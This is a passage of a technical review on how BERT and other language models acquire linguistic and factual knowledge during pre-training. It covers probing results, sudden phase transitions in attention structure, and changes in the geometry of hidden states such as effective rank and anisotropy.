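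Before pre-training, the probes scored above 60% for part of speech and coreference. The hidden states of an untrained BERT still differ from word to word, so a probe can probably memorise each word's usual label. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By step 10,000, part of speech and topic had passed 90% of their final scores. Scores for dependency relations and coreference also made most of their gains in this period, but didn't level off until around step 100,000. Named entity scores were still improving after that, and sentiment and inference scores had a second, smaller rise. Question answering scores stayed close to their 50% baseline for most of training because a linear probe can't solve the task.

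Müller-Eberstein and colleagues summarise this as rapid learning of syntax after 0.5% of training. That describes part of speech well, since 10,000 steps are 0.5% of two million, and BERT had seen about 133 million tokens by then. Dependency relations, a more demanding kind of syntax, took about ten times as long. The timing may depend on the training schedule, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, climbs to its maximum over the same 10,000 steps.

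Scores differed little across the five seeds. The order also held on other kinds of text, such as tweets and telephone conversations, although the scores were lower. Fine-tuning BERT from five points in pre-training gave similar results, with the largest gains for most tasks between steps 1,000 and 20,000. Part-of-speech tagging reached its final score even when fine-tuning started from an untrained model. Scores for dependency relations improved with pre-training up to the last checkpoint, and question answering became usable only after more than 20,000 steps of pre-training.

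### Which words improve late?

The average scores don't show how kinds of words differed. For most parts of speech, scores hardly changed after step 10,000, but nouns kept improving. Among named entities, times and numbers levelled off early, while people and organisations improved a lot later. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that determiners, pronouns and number words are small, stable groups, whereas new nouns and names keep appearing in the training text. Much of the late improvement therefore seems to come from learning about more words after the model has already learned the grammatical categories.

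Some grammatical relations also develop late. Relations involving function words, such as the one between "the" and its noun, settled early, but relations between clauses took until about step 100,000, when the scores for modifiers began to rise more strongly. Sentiment and inference improved at about the same time. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that BERT is learning to combine its knowledge of syntax with context from further away. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the improvements coincide.

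Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, found a similar progression without probes. They tested token reconstruction by giving ALBERT unmasked sentences at many points in pre-training and checking whether its prediction layer returned each input word. ALBERT learned to reconstruct determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. It learned to predict masked words in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately. BERT also learned function words before content words.

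Token frequency explains some of this order. The model learned the 50th to 99th most frequent tokens before rarer ones. But it didn't clearly learn tokens ranked 300 to 349 before those ranked 1,550 to 1,599, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that part of speech also matters.

### Change behind flat scores

The subspace a probe reads from keeps rotating even after the probe's score levels off. The angle between the subspaces at successive checkpoints was around 45 degrees between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and fell to between 5 and 20 degrees by the end of training. The rotation per step slowed much more than this, because the early checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the last ones 100,000.

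Some of this turning may only change the coordinates, which would make no difference to a newly trained probe. But the codelength for part of speech kept falling after its F1 score levelled off, so the hidden states did become better organised. Codelength also kept falling for coreference and inference, where F1 improved little. A probe trained at one checkpoint may therefore fail at a later one, even if the property has become easier to read.

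The angles between probes for different properties also changed during training. Part of speech and dependency relations used similar directions throughout, and named entities overlapped with part of speech and semantic tags. These overlaps were strongest between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps and weakened towards the end of training. Some overlap was present before training, when the hidden states contained no learned information about language. This early overlap probably comes from the labels, because two probes that memorise words will use similar directions if their labels divide the vocabulary in similar ways.

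### When do the layers specialise?

A well-known 2019 paper by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, described an order among the layers of the finished model. Traditional language-processing software worked in stages, from simple properties of words to more complex analyses, and the properties seemed to appear in BERT's layers in a similar order. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a measure from that paper to find out when this order develops:

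centre of gravity = Σₗ αₗ · l

Here αₗ is the weight that a probe gives to layer l, and the weights add up to 1. A probe that relies equally on layers 4 and 8 has a centre of gravity of 6, as does one that uses only layer 6. The measure therefore shows roughly where a property is easiest to read, but not how widely it is spread across layers.

Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centres of gravity for all nine properties dropped into the lower half of the model. They rose together until about step 10,000, then separated and settled by about step 500,000. Syntax and simpler semantic properties ended up near the middle, topic lower down, and sentiment and inference higher up. This pipeline-like order appeared long after most of the properties became readable. At step 10,000, a probe for part of speech was already close to its final score but still drew on much the same layers as the other probes.

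The five seeds agreed closely on these depths, despite the angles of more than 80 degrees between their probes.

Results for ALBERT don't support the idea that BERT learns from the bottom up, finishing its lower layers before the higher ones. Chiang and colleagues tracked an attention head in which tokens mostly attend to nearby positions. This pattern formed in layer 8 before layer 2, and in layer 1 last. However, all of ALBERT's layers share the same weights, so other models may behave differently.

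### Does syntax come before semantics?

Chiang and colleagues concluded that syntax and semantics develop at the same time. They probed ALBERT for two syntactic properties, part of speech and constituents (phrases such as "my dog"), and two semantic ones, coreference and semantic roles. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "the dog chased the cat", for example, the dog is the one acting. All four scores rose quickly and then levelled off, and probes of BERT showed a similar trend. The score for semantic roles peaked at around 150,000 of the million pre-training steps and then fell slightly.

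*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion with a RoBERTa model trained on WikiText-103, a relatively small collection of Wikipedia articles. Scores for part of speech, constituents and parse-tree structure were close to their best after 30 to 60 passes through the data, while scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving.

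In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on much more text (205 gigabytes) and saved about 62 checkpoints. They treated linguistic knowledge as one group and compared it with factual and commonsense knowledge. The table shows these results alongside those for BERT.

| Study | Model and length of training | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | BERT-base, 2 million steps | Part of speech and topic, by 10,000 steps | Dependency relations and coreference, by about 100,000; further gains in names, sentiment and inference |
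| Chiang and colleagues | ALBERT-base, 1 million steps | All four linguistic properties, mostly in the first 100,000 steps | Slight decline in semantic roles after 150,000 |
| Nikoulina and colleagues | RoBERTa, about 450 passes | Three syntactic properties, by 30–60 passes | Names and semantic roles |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, 1 million steps | Linguistic probes, 97% of the improvement by 200,000 steps | Most tests of facts and common sense, after 500,000 |

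Part of the disagreement is about time scale. BERT's knowledge of part of speech levelled off at around 10,000 steps, and its knowledge of dependency relations at around 100,000. On a graph of a million steps, both would rise steeply near the left edge, as the four properties do in ALBERT, and could look as if they were learned at the same time.

The label "semantic" also covers very different tasks. Semantic roles are closely related to grammar, because whoever performs the action is often the subject. Recognising names depends more on having seen them before. Topic is about meaning, yet it was among the first properties that probes could read from BERT. Even tasks with the same name can differ. In the BERT study, the coreference probe only had to decide whether a token took part in any coreference, and recognising pronouns already helps with that.

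The clearest contradiction is in semantic roles, where probe performance declined in ALBERT but kept improving in RoBERTa. The difference may come from the probes. Both studies are based on a probing method that normally combines all layers and allows a more complex classifier, but Chiang and colleagues used linear classifiers on a single layer, and their main results come from layer 8. If information about semantic roles moved to other layers during training, a probe of layer 8 would show a loss that a probe of the whole model would not. Such a move is plausible because properties gradually separate by depth in BERT. Chiang and colleagues also describe the decline as a loss of information in particular layers.

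Many of these studies also measure progress relative to a property's best score. This makes properties that a probe can partly solve by memorising words, such as part of speech, appear to develop earlier than they would by a stricter measure. Suppose two properties both end at 90%, but one starts at 60% because a probe can memorise words and the other starts at 0%. The first reaches 81%, nine tenths of its final score, after 70% of its improvement, while the second needs 90% of its improvement. Measuring codelength relative to the untrained model reduces this problem, and the BERT study found the same general order with this measure.

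When a property is learned may depend more on its difficulty than on whether it is syntactic or semantic. Nikoulina and colleagues also removed weights from trained models and found that removing up to 60% did little harm to word prediction. As they removed more, part-of-speech scores fell slowly, while constituent scores fell much faster. Both properties are syntactic, but identifying a phrase requires combining information from several words. The property that is learned first also seems to need the least capacity.

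### Does factual knowledge keep growing?

To test factual knowledge, researchers usually leave the model unchanged and have it fill in a blank. Chiang and colleagues used sentences such as "The headquarter of [X] is in [Y]", with the answer masked, and counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's first choice. ALBERT's accuracy rose early in pre-training and stayed high for some types of fact, but for others it fluctuated, or rose and then fell. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model forgets facts it hasn't seen recently.

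One of the paper's examples allows a different explanation. ALBERT's top prediction for completing "Hamburg airport is named after" was "Hamburg" at 200,000 steps but "him" at 500,000 and at a million. "Hamburg airport is named after him" is an ordinary sentence, so the model may still associate the airport with the city but rank a more common completion higher. A test that checks only the top prediction can't show whether the model lost the association or just ranked another word above it.

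Liu, Wang and colleagues found slower but continuing growth in some kinds of knowledge. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of test. Chiang and colleagues drew their questions from part of T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia. RoBERTa's accuracy on T-REx also levelled off quickly, but it kept improving on questions based on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The models also differed, as ALBERT has about a tenth as many weights as RoBERTa-base and was trained on far less text, which may have limited the number of facts it could store.

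The kind of training text affected factual knowledge more than grammar. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained further models on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, using about the same amount of text for each. All three models learned linguistic knowledge first, but the one trained on stories learned facts very slowly. Training on 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia instead of 4 made little difference, even to knowledge of facts taken from Wikipedia. They trained only one model on each collection, so chance could account for the smaller differences.

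Fine-tuning the RoBERTa checkpoints gave a similar order. The score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical reached 97% of its best value after 16% of pre-training, and the score for classifying sentiment did so after 32%. Tasks designed to require common sense took longer. In ALBERT, most of the benefit for fine-tuning also came early, with an average GLUE score of 80.2 after 250,000 steps and 81.5 after a million.

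### Does BERT infer new facts from old ones?

RoBERTa made much less progress on tests of reasoning. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, its comparisons of object sizes were no better than chance throughout training. Its accuracy in choosing between words such as "never" and "always" in "A chicken [MASK] has horns" was highest before training began. These results come from an encoder with 125 million weights, tested without fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

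*Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* (Porada, Sordoni and Cheung, 2021) examines how BERT acquires knowledge. BERT gives a high probability to "fly" in "A robin can ___". It could have inferred this from the facts that robins are birds and that birds can fly, or learned that "robin" and "fly" often occur together.

They trained a BERT-base for a million steps and intervened at 20 checkpoints. Each time, they inserted 20 premises such as "A bird can fly" into a training batch, made one update to the weights and measured how the probability of a related statement changed:

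change = log p(statement after the update) − log p(statement before the update)

If BERT draws the inference, an update on "A bird can fly" should make "A robin can fly" more likely. The control replaced the correct answer with one that would fit another animal, such as a fish. The experiment used 711 examples, each tested in five different batches.

BERT's knowledge of the conclusions grew during pre-training, in that correct answers became increasingly likely relative to the controls, but the effect of the premises did not grow. Towards the end of training, learning that birds can fly raised the probability of the correct conclusion no more than the control's. Throughout the second half of training, it even raised the probability of "A robin is a fish" more than that of "A robin is a bird". Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT acquired this knowledge from words that occur together rather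 than by inference.

The experiment is good evidence against an immediate effect of one fact on another, but it doesn't rule out effects that build up over many updates. It also doesn't show that BERT can't use such rules. When Porada and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to judge conclusions about new animals and objects from a stated premise, it was right 89% of the time.

### Is the order specific to masked training?

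Saphra and Lopez's model was left-to-right, so at least the early appearance of part of speech isn't specific to masked training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked more closely at subject-verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three left-to-right models with about a billion weights each.

Their method uses a crosscoder, a small network trained on the hidden states that several checkpoints produce for the same text. It describes these states with one shared list of features f, here 16,384 of them, of which usually only one or two hundred are active for a given token. It then reconstructs the hidden state of each checkpoint c with separate weights:

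reconstructed state at c = W(c) f + b(c)

Because the features are shared, researchers can follow each one from checkpoint to checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing a feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and compared this effect across checkpoints.

Pythia's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, or 1.4% of its training. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular words or word parts, such as "woman" or the ending "-ans". Later features responded to broader groups, such as plural nouns for people or nouns formed from verbs. Some became important only after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features shared across languages increasingly replaced language-specific ones, though less so for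 Hindi and Arabic.

This resembles how BERT keeps changing while its scores stay flat, and it adds evidence that the changing features affect the model's output. But people had to decide what each feature responds to, and some features had no clear interpretation. The study also covered only agreement, so it can't show whether syntax comes before semantics.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested a much wider range of abilities in left-to-right models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

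The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. Copying and simple coreference came first, then changes to letters and word forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Arithmetic and multi-step reasoning came late. This agrees with the broad pattern in masked models, which learn word forms and grammar before world knowledge. Combined tasks usually appeared after their components, but 22 of 76 appeared before at least one component.

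The agreement between models depended on the fixed threshold. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu, Sun and colleagues instead measured how long each model took to reach a given fraction of its own best score. A weak model can reach most of its best score early without ever doing the task well, which is also a reason for caution about the studies of masked models that use relative thresholds.

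The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show the order in which grammar itself develops, since Pythia had mostly learned agreement by 4 billion. A comparison of masked and left-to-right training with the Ettin pairs may have the same problem. If the Ettin checkpoints are spread evenly over training, they are more than 8 billion tokens apart, and researchers would have to add earlier ones.

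Liu, Sun and colleagues also found that the hidden states contain information about the order. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations at the point where it begins its answer, using only prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to improve along similar curves. From this similarity alone, they could predict the learning curve of a combined task they had left out, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The predictions were less accurate when based only on simple tasks, so the curves of combined tasks share something that their components don't capture.

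## Does pre-training change the hidden states gradually or in phases?

Pre-training changes the hidden states both gradually and in phases. Probes show that many properties become easier to read from them over hundreds of thousands of steps. BERT can also go through a short phase in which the loss falls steeply, attention heads begin to follow grammatical relations between words, and the model starts to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

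### A steep drop in the loss

For *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT-base from three random seeds on books and Wikipedia, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step. They analyzed the first 300,000 steps, because some runs became numerically unstable after that. A language model's loss usually falls smoothly, but in all three runs it dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

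To find out what BERT was learning during the drop, the researchers tracked syntactic attention structure, the tendency of individual attention heads to specialise in particular grammatical relations. In a dependency parse, every word except the main one depends on another word, called its parent. In "my dog is hairy", for example, "my" depends on "dog". One head may link possessives like "my" to their nouns, while another links verbs to their objects.

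The score for this structure treats each head as a simple parser. For word i, the head's guess at the parent is the word that shares the largest attention weight with i in either direction:

guess(i) = the word j with the highest max(weight(i, j), weight(j, i))

For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues pick the head that predicts parents most accurately. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which the chosen head predicts the correct parent. They compute it on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*.

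A high UAS requires only one good head per relation out of BERT-base's 144. The head is also chosen using the correct relation, so a high score doesn't mean that BERT could parse a sentence this way. As the norm-based analyses showed, a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little to a hidden state. UAS therefore measures only where attention goes, which is part of what determines the next hidden state.

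### Attention structure comes first, grammar second

Chen and colleagues tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other isn't, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". They masked each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the original tokens. BERT got a pair right if the acceptable sentence had the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

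They date a sudden change in any score f by finding the training step t at which its slope increases most:

break(f, Δ) = the t with the highest [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose Δ is 5,000 steps and UAS is 20% at step 15,000, 22% at 20,000, 50% at 25,000 and 55% at 30,000. The value at step 20,000 is 28 − 2 = 26, and at step 25,000 it is 5 − 28 = −23. The break is at step 20,000, where the steep rise begins. The formula can locate a sudden change, but it can't show that one occurred, because it returns a step for any curve, even a smooth one.

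In all three runs, UAS rose sharply over a short period as the loss began to fall steeply. Chen and colleagues call this the structure onset. Scores on most GLUE tasks after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and shortly afterwards BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, at what they call the capabilities onset. Accuracy clearly improved on most BLiMP sets, although on some of them it first dipped at the structure onset.

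Sudden jumps can come from the way researchers measure progress. Accuracy, for instance, can jump when the probability of the correct answer rises steadily and passes that of the alternative. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced UAS with the average attention weight on grammatical neighbours, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct answer. Both new measures still changed abruptly. The learning rate is an unlikely cause, because it peaked at step 10,000 and then declined steadily. The jumps also remained when Chen and colleagues measured training by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

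A sudden fall in the loss can follow slower changes inside a model. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained one-layer left-to-right Transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Early in training, the hidden states of different tokens became almost parallel, reaching an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, then dropped. During this plateau, the hidden states were already moving apart again, and the share of attention on the correct positions was growing.

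Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention weights on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, which also limited the peak similarity to about 0.6. Reducing these weights prolonged the plateau. Starting with already trained attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting with an already trained feed-forward step didn't. Learning where to attend was therefore the bottleneck in this task.

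The same pattern of a plateau and a drop occurs in masked training on an artificial task. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a BERT model to fill in missing numbers in a matrix whose entries follow a hidden regularity. The model first copied the masked input, then suddenly became accurate as its attention heads took on interpretable patterns. In BERT trained on language, the attention scores also rise abruptly, at least at the spacing of Chen and colleagues' checkpoints, but more frequent checkpoints might show a more gradual start.

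### Intrinsic dimension rises between the two onsets

Chen and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying among the data. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even though it lies in a plane, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards along it. Hidden states of 768 numbers can likewise have an intrinsic dimension much lower than 768.

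The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, needs only two distances for each point. Let r₁ be the distance to the nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to the second nearest, and μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are evenly spread at this small scale and have intrinsic dimension d, the share of points with a ratio below μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

so d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ. On a line, half of the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In two dimensions the median ratio is 1.41, and in 20 dimensions it is only 1.04. In a space with many dimensions there is much more room slightly farther out, so the second neighbour is rarely much more distant than the first.

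In BERT, this estimate fell for most of training, and fell steeply just before the structure onset. It rose between the structure and capabilities onsets, then slowly fell again. The squared length of the loss gradient, Chen and colleagues' second measure of complexity, also rose sharply while the attention structure formed and declined after the capabilities onset. A third measure, the size of the weights, increased throughout training.

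Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the later fall as compression, in line with information bottleneck theory. But as with the earlier clustering estimates, a falling value isn't evidence that BERT discards information. The estimates come only from the CLS token, which may behave differently from ordinary words. The rise is useful mainly as a sign that the hidden states, and not just the attention weights, were reorganising.

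### Suppressing and promoting the structure

The order of the two onsets suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but a third change could have caused both. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(i, j), summed over all pairs of a word and its parent

Here γ(i, j) is the highest attention weight from i to j in any head of any layer, plus the highest from j to i. Training with a positive λ penalises attention between grammatical neighbours and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards such attention and promotes the structure. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations for the Wikipedia text.

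They trained three versions with this term, each with three seeds. One promoted the structure throughout, one suppressed it throughout, and one suppressed it for the first 3,000 steps and then used the ordinary loss. The table gives the average results after 100,000 and 300,000 steps, with GLUE and BLiMP scores as percentages.

| Model | Loss at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 | GLUE at 100,000 | GLUE at 300,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
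|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 2.17 | 59 | 63 | 74 | 77 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 1.76 | 69 | 73 | 67 | 62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout pre-training prevented both onsets. The suppressed model's BLiMP accuracy was 67% after 100,000 steps, compared with 74% for ordinary BERT, and the model didn't catch up later. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But 67% is well above chance, so the model learned some grammar without it. Its GLUE score came within a point of ordinary BERT's by step 300,000, so GLUE performance after fine-tuning seems to depend much less on the structure than BLiMP accuracy does.

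Promoting the structure didn't make a better model either. It helped at first, but the final loss and GLUE scores were the worst of the four, while BLiMP accuracy stayed about the same. In these runs, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before UAS had levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs the structure only up to a certain level.

### The competing strategy

The suppressed model's loss began to fall steeply at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary BERT, and the model was briefly the best of those compared. Chen and colleagues infer that it had learned another way to predict masked words, one that normally competes with the attention structure.

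The test for this strategy was to have the models predict a masked word from text segments of various lengths. As the suppressed model's loss began to fall, its predictions improved first for the longest segments and then for progressively shorter ones. The model also attended less to the nearest words. It therefore seems to rely more on the general content of a passage, such as its topic, than on local grammar. In ordinary BERT, predictions improved at every length at once, although the checkpoints may be too far apart to show whether some lengths improved before others.

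Chen and colleagues then lifted the penalty at different times. After a brief penalty, the attention structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary BERT. A longer penalty delayed and weakened the rise in UAS. If the penalty lasted until the other strategy had taken hold, the sharp rise never came. Models did worst on every overall measure when the penalty ended while that strategy was still taking hold, at around step 6,000.

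Suppression for 3,000 steps gave the best results at step 100,000, but the advantage was small. The loss improved significantly, from 1.77 to 1.75, but the differences in GLUE and BLiMP could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues chose this duration because it gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000, so a comparison at that step favours it. By step 300,000 the advantage had disappeared.

The hidden states followed a similar course. CKA between ordinary and briefly suppressed BERTs fell during the two onsets, then returned to about the level found between ordinary BERTs with different seeds. The predicted probabilities of ordinary and briefly suppressed BERTs remained somewhat further apart than those of two ordinary BERTs. The early intervention thus changed when the phase occurred but produced no lasting gain in quality.

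### What the intervention proves about causes

Changing the attention during training affected BERT's later grammatical ability, which is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the order of the onsets alone. Removing heads from a finished model can't show whether the model needed them to learn an ability, because it may fail without them only because the rest of the network has adapted to them. Chen and colleagues' suppressed model could have learned the ability in another way over the whole of training, but its BLiMP scores were still lower.

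However, the experiment doesn't isolate grammar as the cause. Grammatical neighbours are often close together in a sentence, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed model did pay less attention to nearby words, which could partly explain its grammatical weakness. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated.

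Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause may be something closely associated with the structure they measured. BLiMP accuracy always rose after UAS did, even when they changed when UAS rose, so a coincidence of timing is unlikely. But the general ability to use nearby words could have shifted along with UAS.

Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs, UAS had no significant correlation with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. This need not contradict the experiment. It would be expected if the structure only has to reach a threshold, because all of the models would have passed it. The result also suggests that UAS should not be used to rank finished models.

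The phase isn't specific to masked training. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) found sudden rises in UAS followed by better BLiMP scores in left-to-right models, including small GPT-2-type models and Pythia. When Aoyama and Wilcox added Chen and colleagues' penalty to the training of two-layer models, UAS and BLiMP accuracy both fell, but the models became better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Ordinary models tend to get worse at this after the transition.

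### Why do probes find a steep phase earlier?

In the previous section's probing experiments, scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, well before the drop in loss that Chen and colleagues observed. Both groups trained BERT-base with batches of 256 sequences and warmed up the learning rate to the same maximum over the first 10,000 steps. Their results conflict partly because their training differed in other ways and partly because they measured different things.

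Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used pairs of sentences for the early checkpoints, with an average of about 52 tokens per pair (5.7 billion tokens in 109 million pairs). Chen and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens. If these were full, their models processed about 131,000 tokens per step, roughly ten times as many as Müller-Eberstein's, and had seen about 2.6 billion tokens by step 20,000. Müller-Eberstein's models had seen about 133 million by step 10,000. The gap is therefore wider in tokens than in steps.

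The longer sequences may have delayed the attention structure, though neither group tested this. An attention head that hasn't specialised yet spreads its attention over all the tokens. A word's grammatical parent receives about 2% of this attention in a 52-token sequence but only 0.2% in a 512-token one, so the parent initially has less effect on the prediction. The training objectives may also have differed, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues included next-sentence prediction, which doesn't appear in the loss that Chen and colleagues give.

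Aoyama and Wilcox also found that no fixed amount of text triggers the phase. It came after about 64 million tokens in some of their small models and about 2 billion in Pythia. The timing depended on the number of weight updates as well as the number of tokens. A model trained with small batches makes more updates on the same text, so it can reach the phase after fewer tokens.

The MultiBERTs provide the best evidence that training explains part of the gap. When Chen and colleagues measured the released MultiBERTs checkpoints, UAS had risen and levelled off by step 20,000, and BLiMP accuracy seemed to have jumped by then too. These changes came later in their own models. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' early checkpoints start from the same initial weights as the MultiBERTs, so the attention structure in Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' models may have formed at about the time the probe scores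 rose.

The measures would probably place the change at different points in training, even on the same model. A probe for dependency relations only has to classify a word's relation to its parent, not find the parent, so memorising words helps it. UAS requires an attention head to pick out the correct parent, and BLiMP requires the model's own predictions to favour the grammatical sentence. Probes would therefore plausibly detect syntactic information first.

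In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' runs, the loss was already falling after about 100 steps, roughly a tenth of the number it took for the probes to improve. At that stage, a model can lower its loss by learning which words are common, without learning any grammar. This early fall is separate from the steep drop that Chen and colleagues studied.

"Steep" also means something different in each case. The total amount of training increases tenfold from step 1,000 to step 10,000, but only by half from step 20,000 to step 30,000. The probe results show a period of fast learning, whereas Chen and colleagues' results show a much more sudden change within a run. The early MultiBERT-type checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart up to step 20,000, so calculating UAS and BLiMP accuracy for them would show whether the fast learning and the sudden change coincide.

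### Anisotropy and effective rank

The studies so far measure when particular abilities change during pre-training. Another approach is to examine how the hidden states as a whole are distributed in vector space and whether this distribution changes in phases.

Hidden states are anisotropic if they concentrate in a few directions instead of spreading evenly. This can mean that all the vectors point roughly the same way, as in the last layer of GPT-2, or that they differ from one another mainly along a few directions. Subtracting the mean vector can remove the first pattern but not the second.

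Effective rank measures the second pattern. After subtracting the mean, one finds the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary and calculates the share pᵢ of the total variance that lies along each. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 768 if the variance is equal in all 768 directions and 1 if it all lies along one direction. The four-point square from the comparison of similarity measures has an effective rank of 2. After the tenfold stretch, 99% of the variance lies along one axis and the effective rank falls to 1.06, although the points still occupy two dimensions.

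Effective rank and intrinsic dimension can therefore differ. Points around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an effective rank of 2, because they vary equally along both axes. If hidden states vary hugely along one direction and slightly along 30 others, their effective rank is close to 1, but their intrinsic dimension, estimated from nearest neighbours, may still be high.

### Three phases in left-to-right models

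*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks effective rank in the OLMo and Pythia families of left-to-right models. The researchers ran up to 15,000 texts through each checkpoint and used the final hidden state of the last token, from which the model predicts the next token. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

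The first phase coincides with learning-rate warm-up. Effective rank collapses, and the model produces repetitive text that hardly depends on the input. Using a different measure, Gopalani and Hu also found repetition and nearly parallel hidden states early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, which supports this part of the sequence.

Effective rank then increases two- to threefold in a phase that Li and colleagues call entropy-seeking. Meanwhile, Pythia's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text. In the third phase, called compression-seeking, effective rank falls and this match stops improving. Most of the gain on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, occurs in this phase. The same three phases appear in the intermediate layers and in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Late in its training, one OLMo model seemed to begin another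 round of expansion and compression.

To explain the sequence, they analysed a simple linear model that sorts inputs into classes, as a language model sorts contexts by their next token. Training first separates the common classes, which expands the space, and later separates the rare ones. Directions with more variance also grow faster, so the model increasingly uses the dominant ones to encode new distinctions. The space compressed only when some classes were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. With squared error instead of the usual loss, the space expanded and then levelled off.

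Directions with little variance can still matter when effective rank is low. A Pythia model with a billion weights correctly answered 84% of the questions on SciQ, a four-choice science test. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, accuracy fell to 23%, about the level of guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. The directions that dominate effective rank contributed almost nothing on this test, so effective rank describes the shape of the space better than its usefulness. Li and colleagues also point out that the links they found between phases and abilities are mainly correlations.

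### Do encoders follow the same phases?

Li and colleagues did not test encoders, but BERT meets the conditions of their theory. It uses 768-dimensional vectors to predict among about 30,000 tokens of very uneven frequency, and it trains with the same type of loss. This gives some reason to expect similar phases in BERT, but the theory leaves out attention and everything else that makes a Transformer different from a linear model.

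Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on encoders in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They studied two sizes of EuroBERT, the French encoder ModernCamemBERT and seven left-to-right models. They propose that anisotropy arises because training strengthens the directions in which the hidden states already vary most, making those directions more dominant.

To test this, they took hidden states from the first 30% of training and found a few directions that accounted for most of their variation. They then compared the strength of the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the weights, along these dominant directions and along an equal number of perpendicular ones. In the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT, the gradient was 21 times as strong along the dominant directions early in training, but only 2.3 times as strong in the last 30%. In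 most of the models, removing the dominant directions also left the gradient more evenly spread than removing the same number of other directions.

Bernas and colleagues conclude that anisotropy forms mainly early in training. The ratio in ModernCamemBERT's middle layer rose from 66 to 337, which doesn't fit the later weakening. Part of the effect is also built into the calculation, because a weight matrix's gradient is the product of the incoming hidden states and the backpropagated errors, so it tends to be larger where the hidden states vary more. This supports the proposed mechanism but makes high ratios weaker evidence for it.

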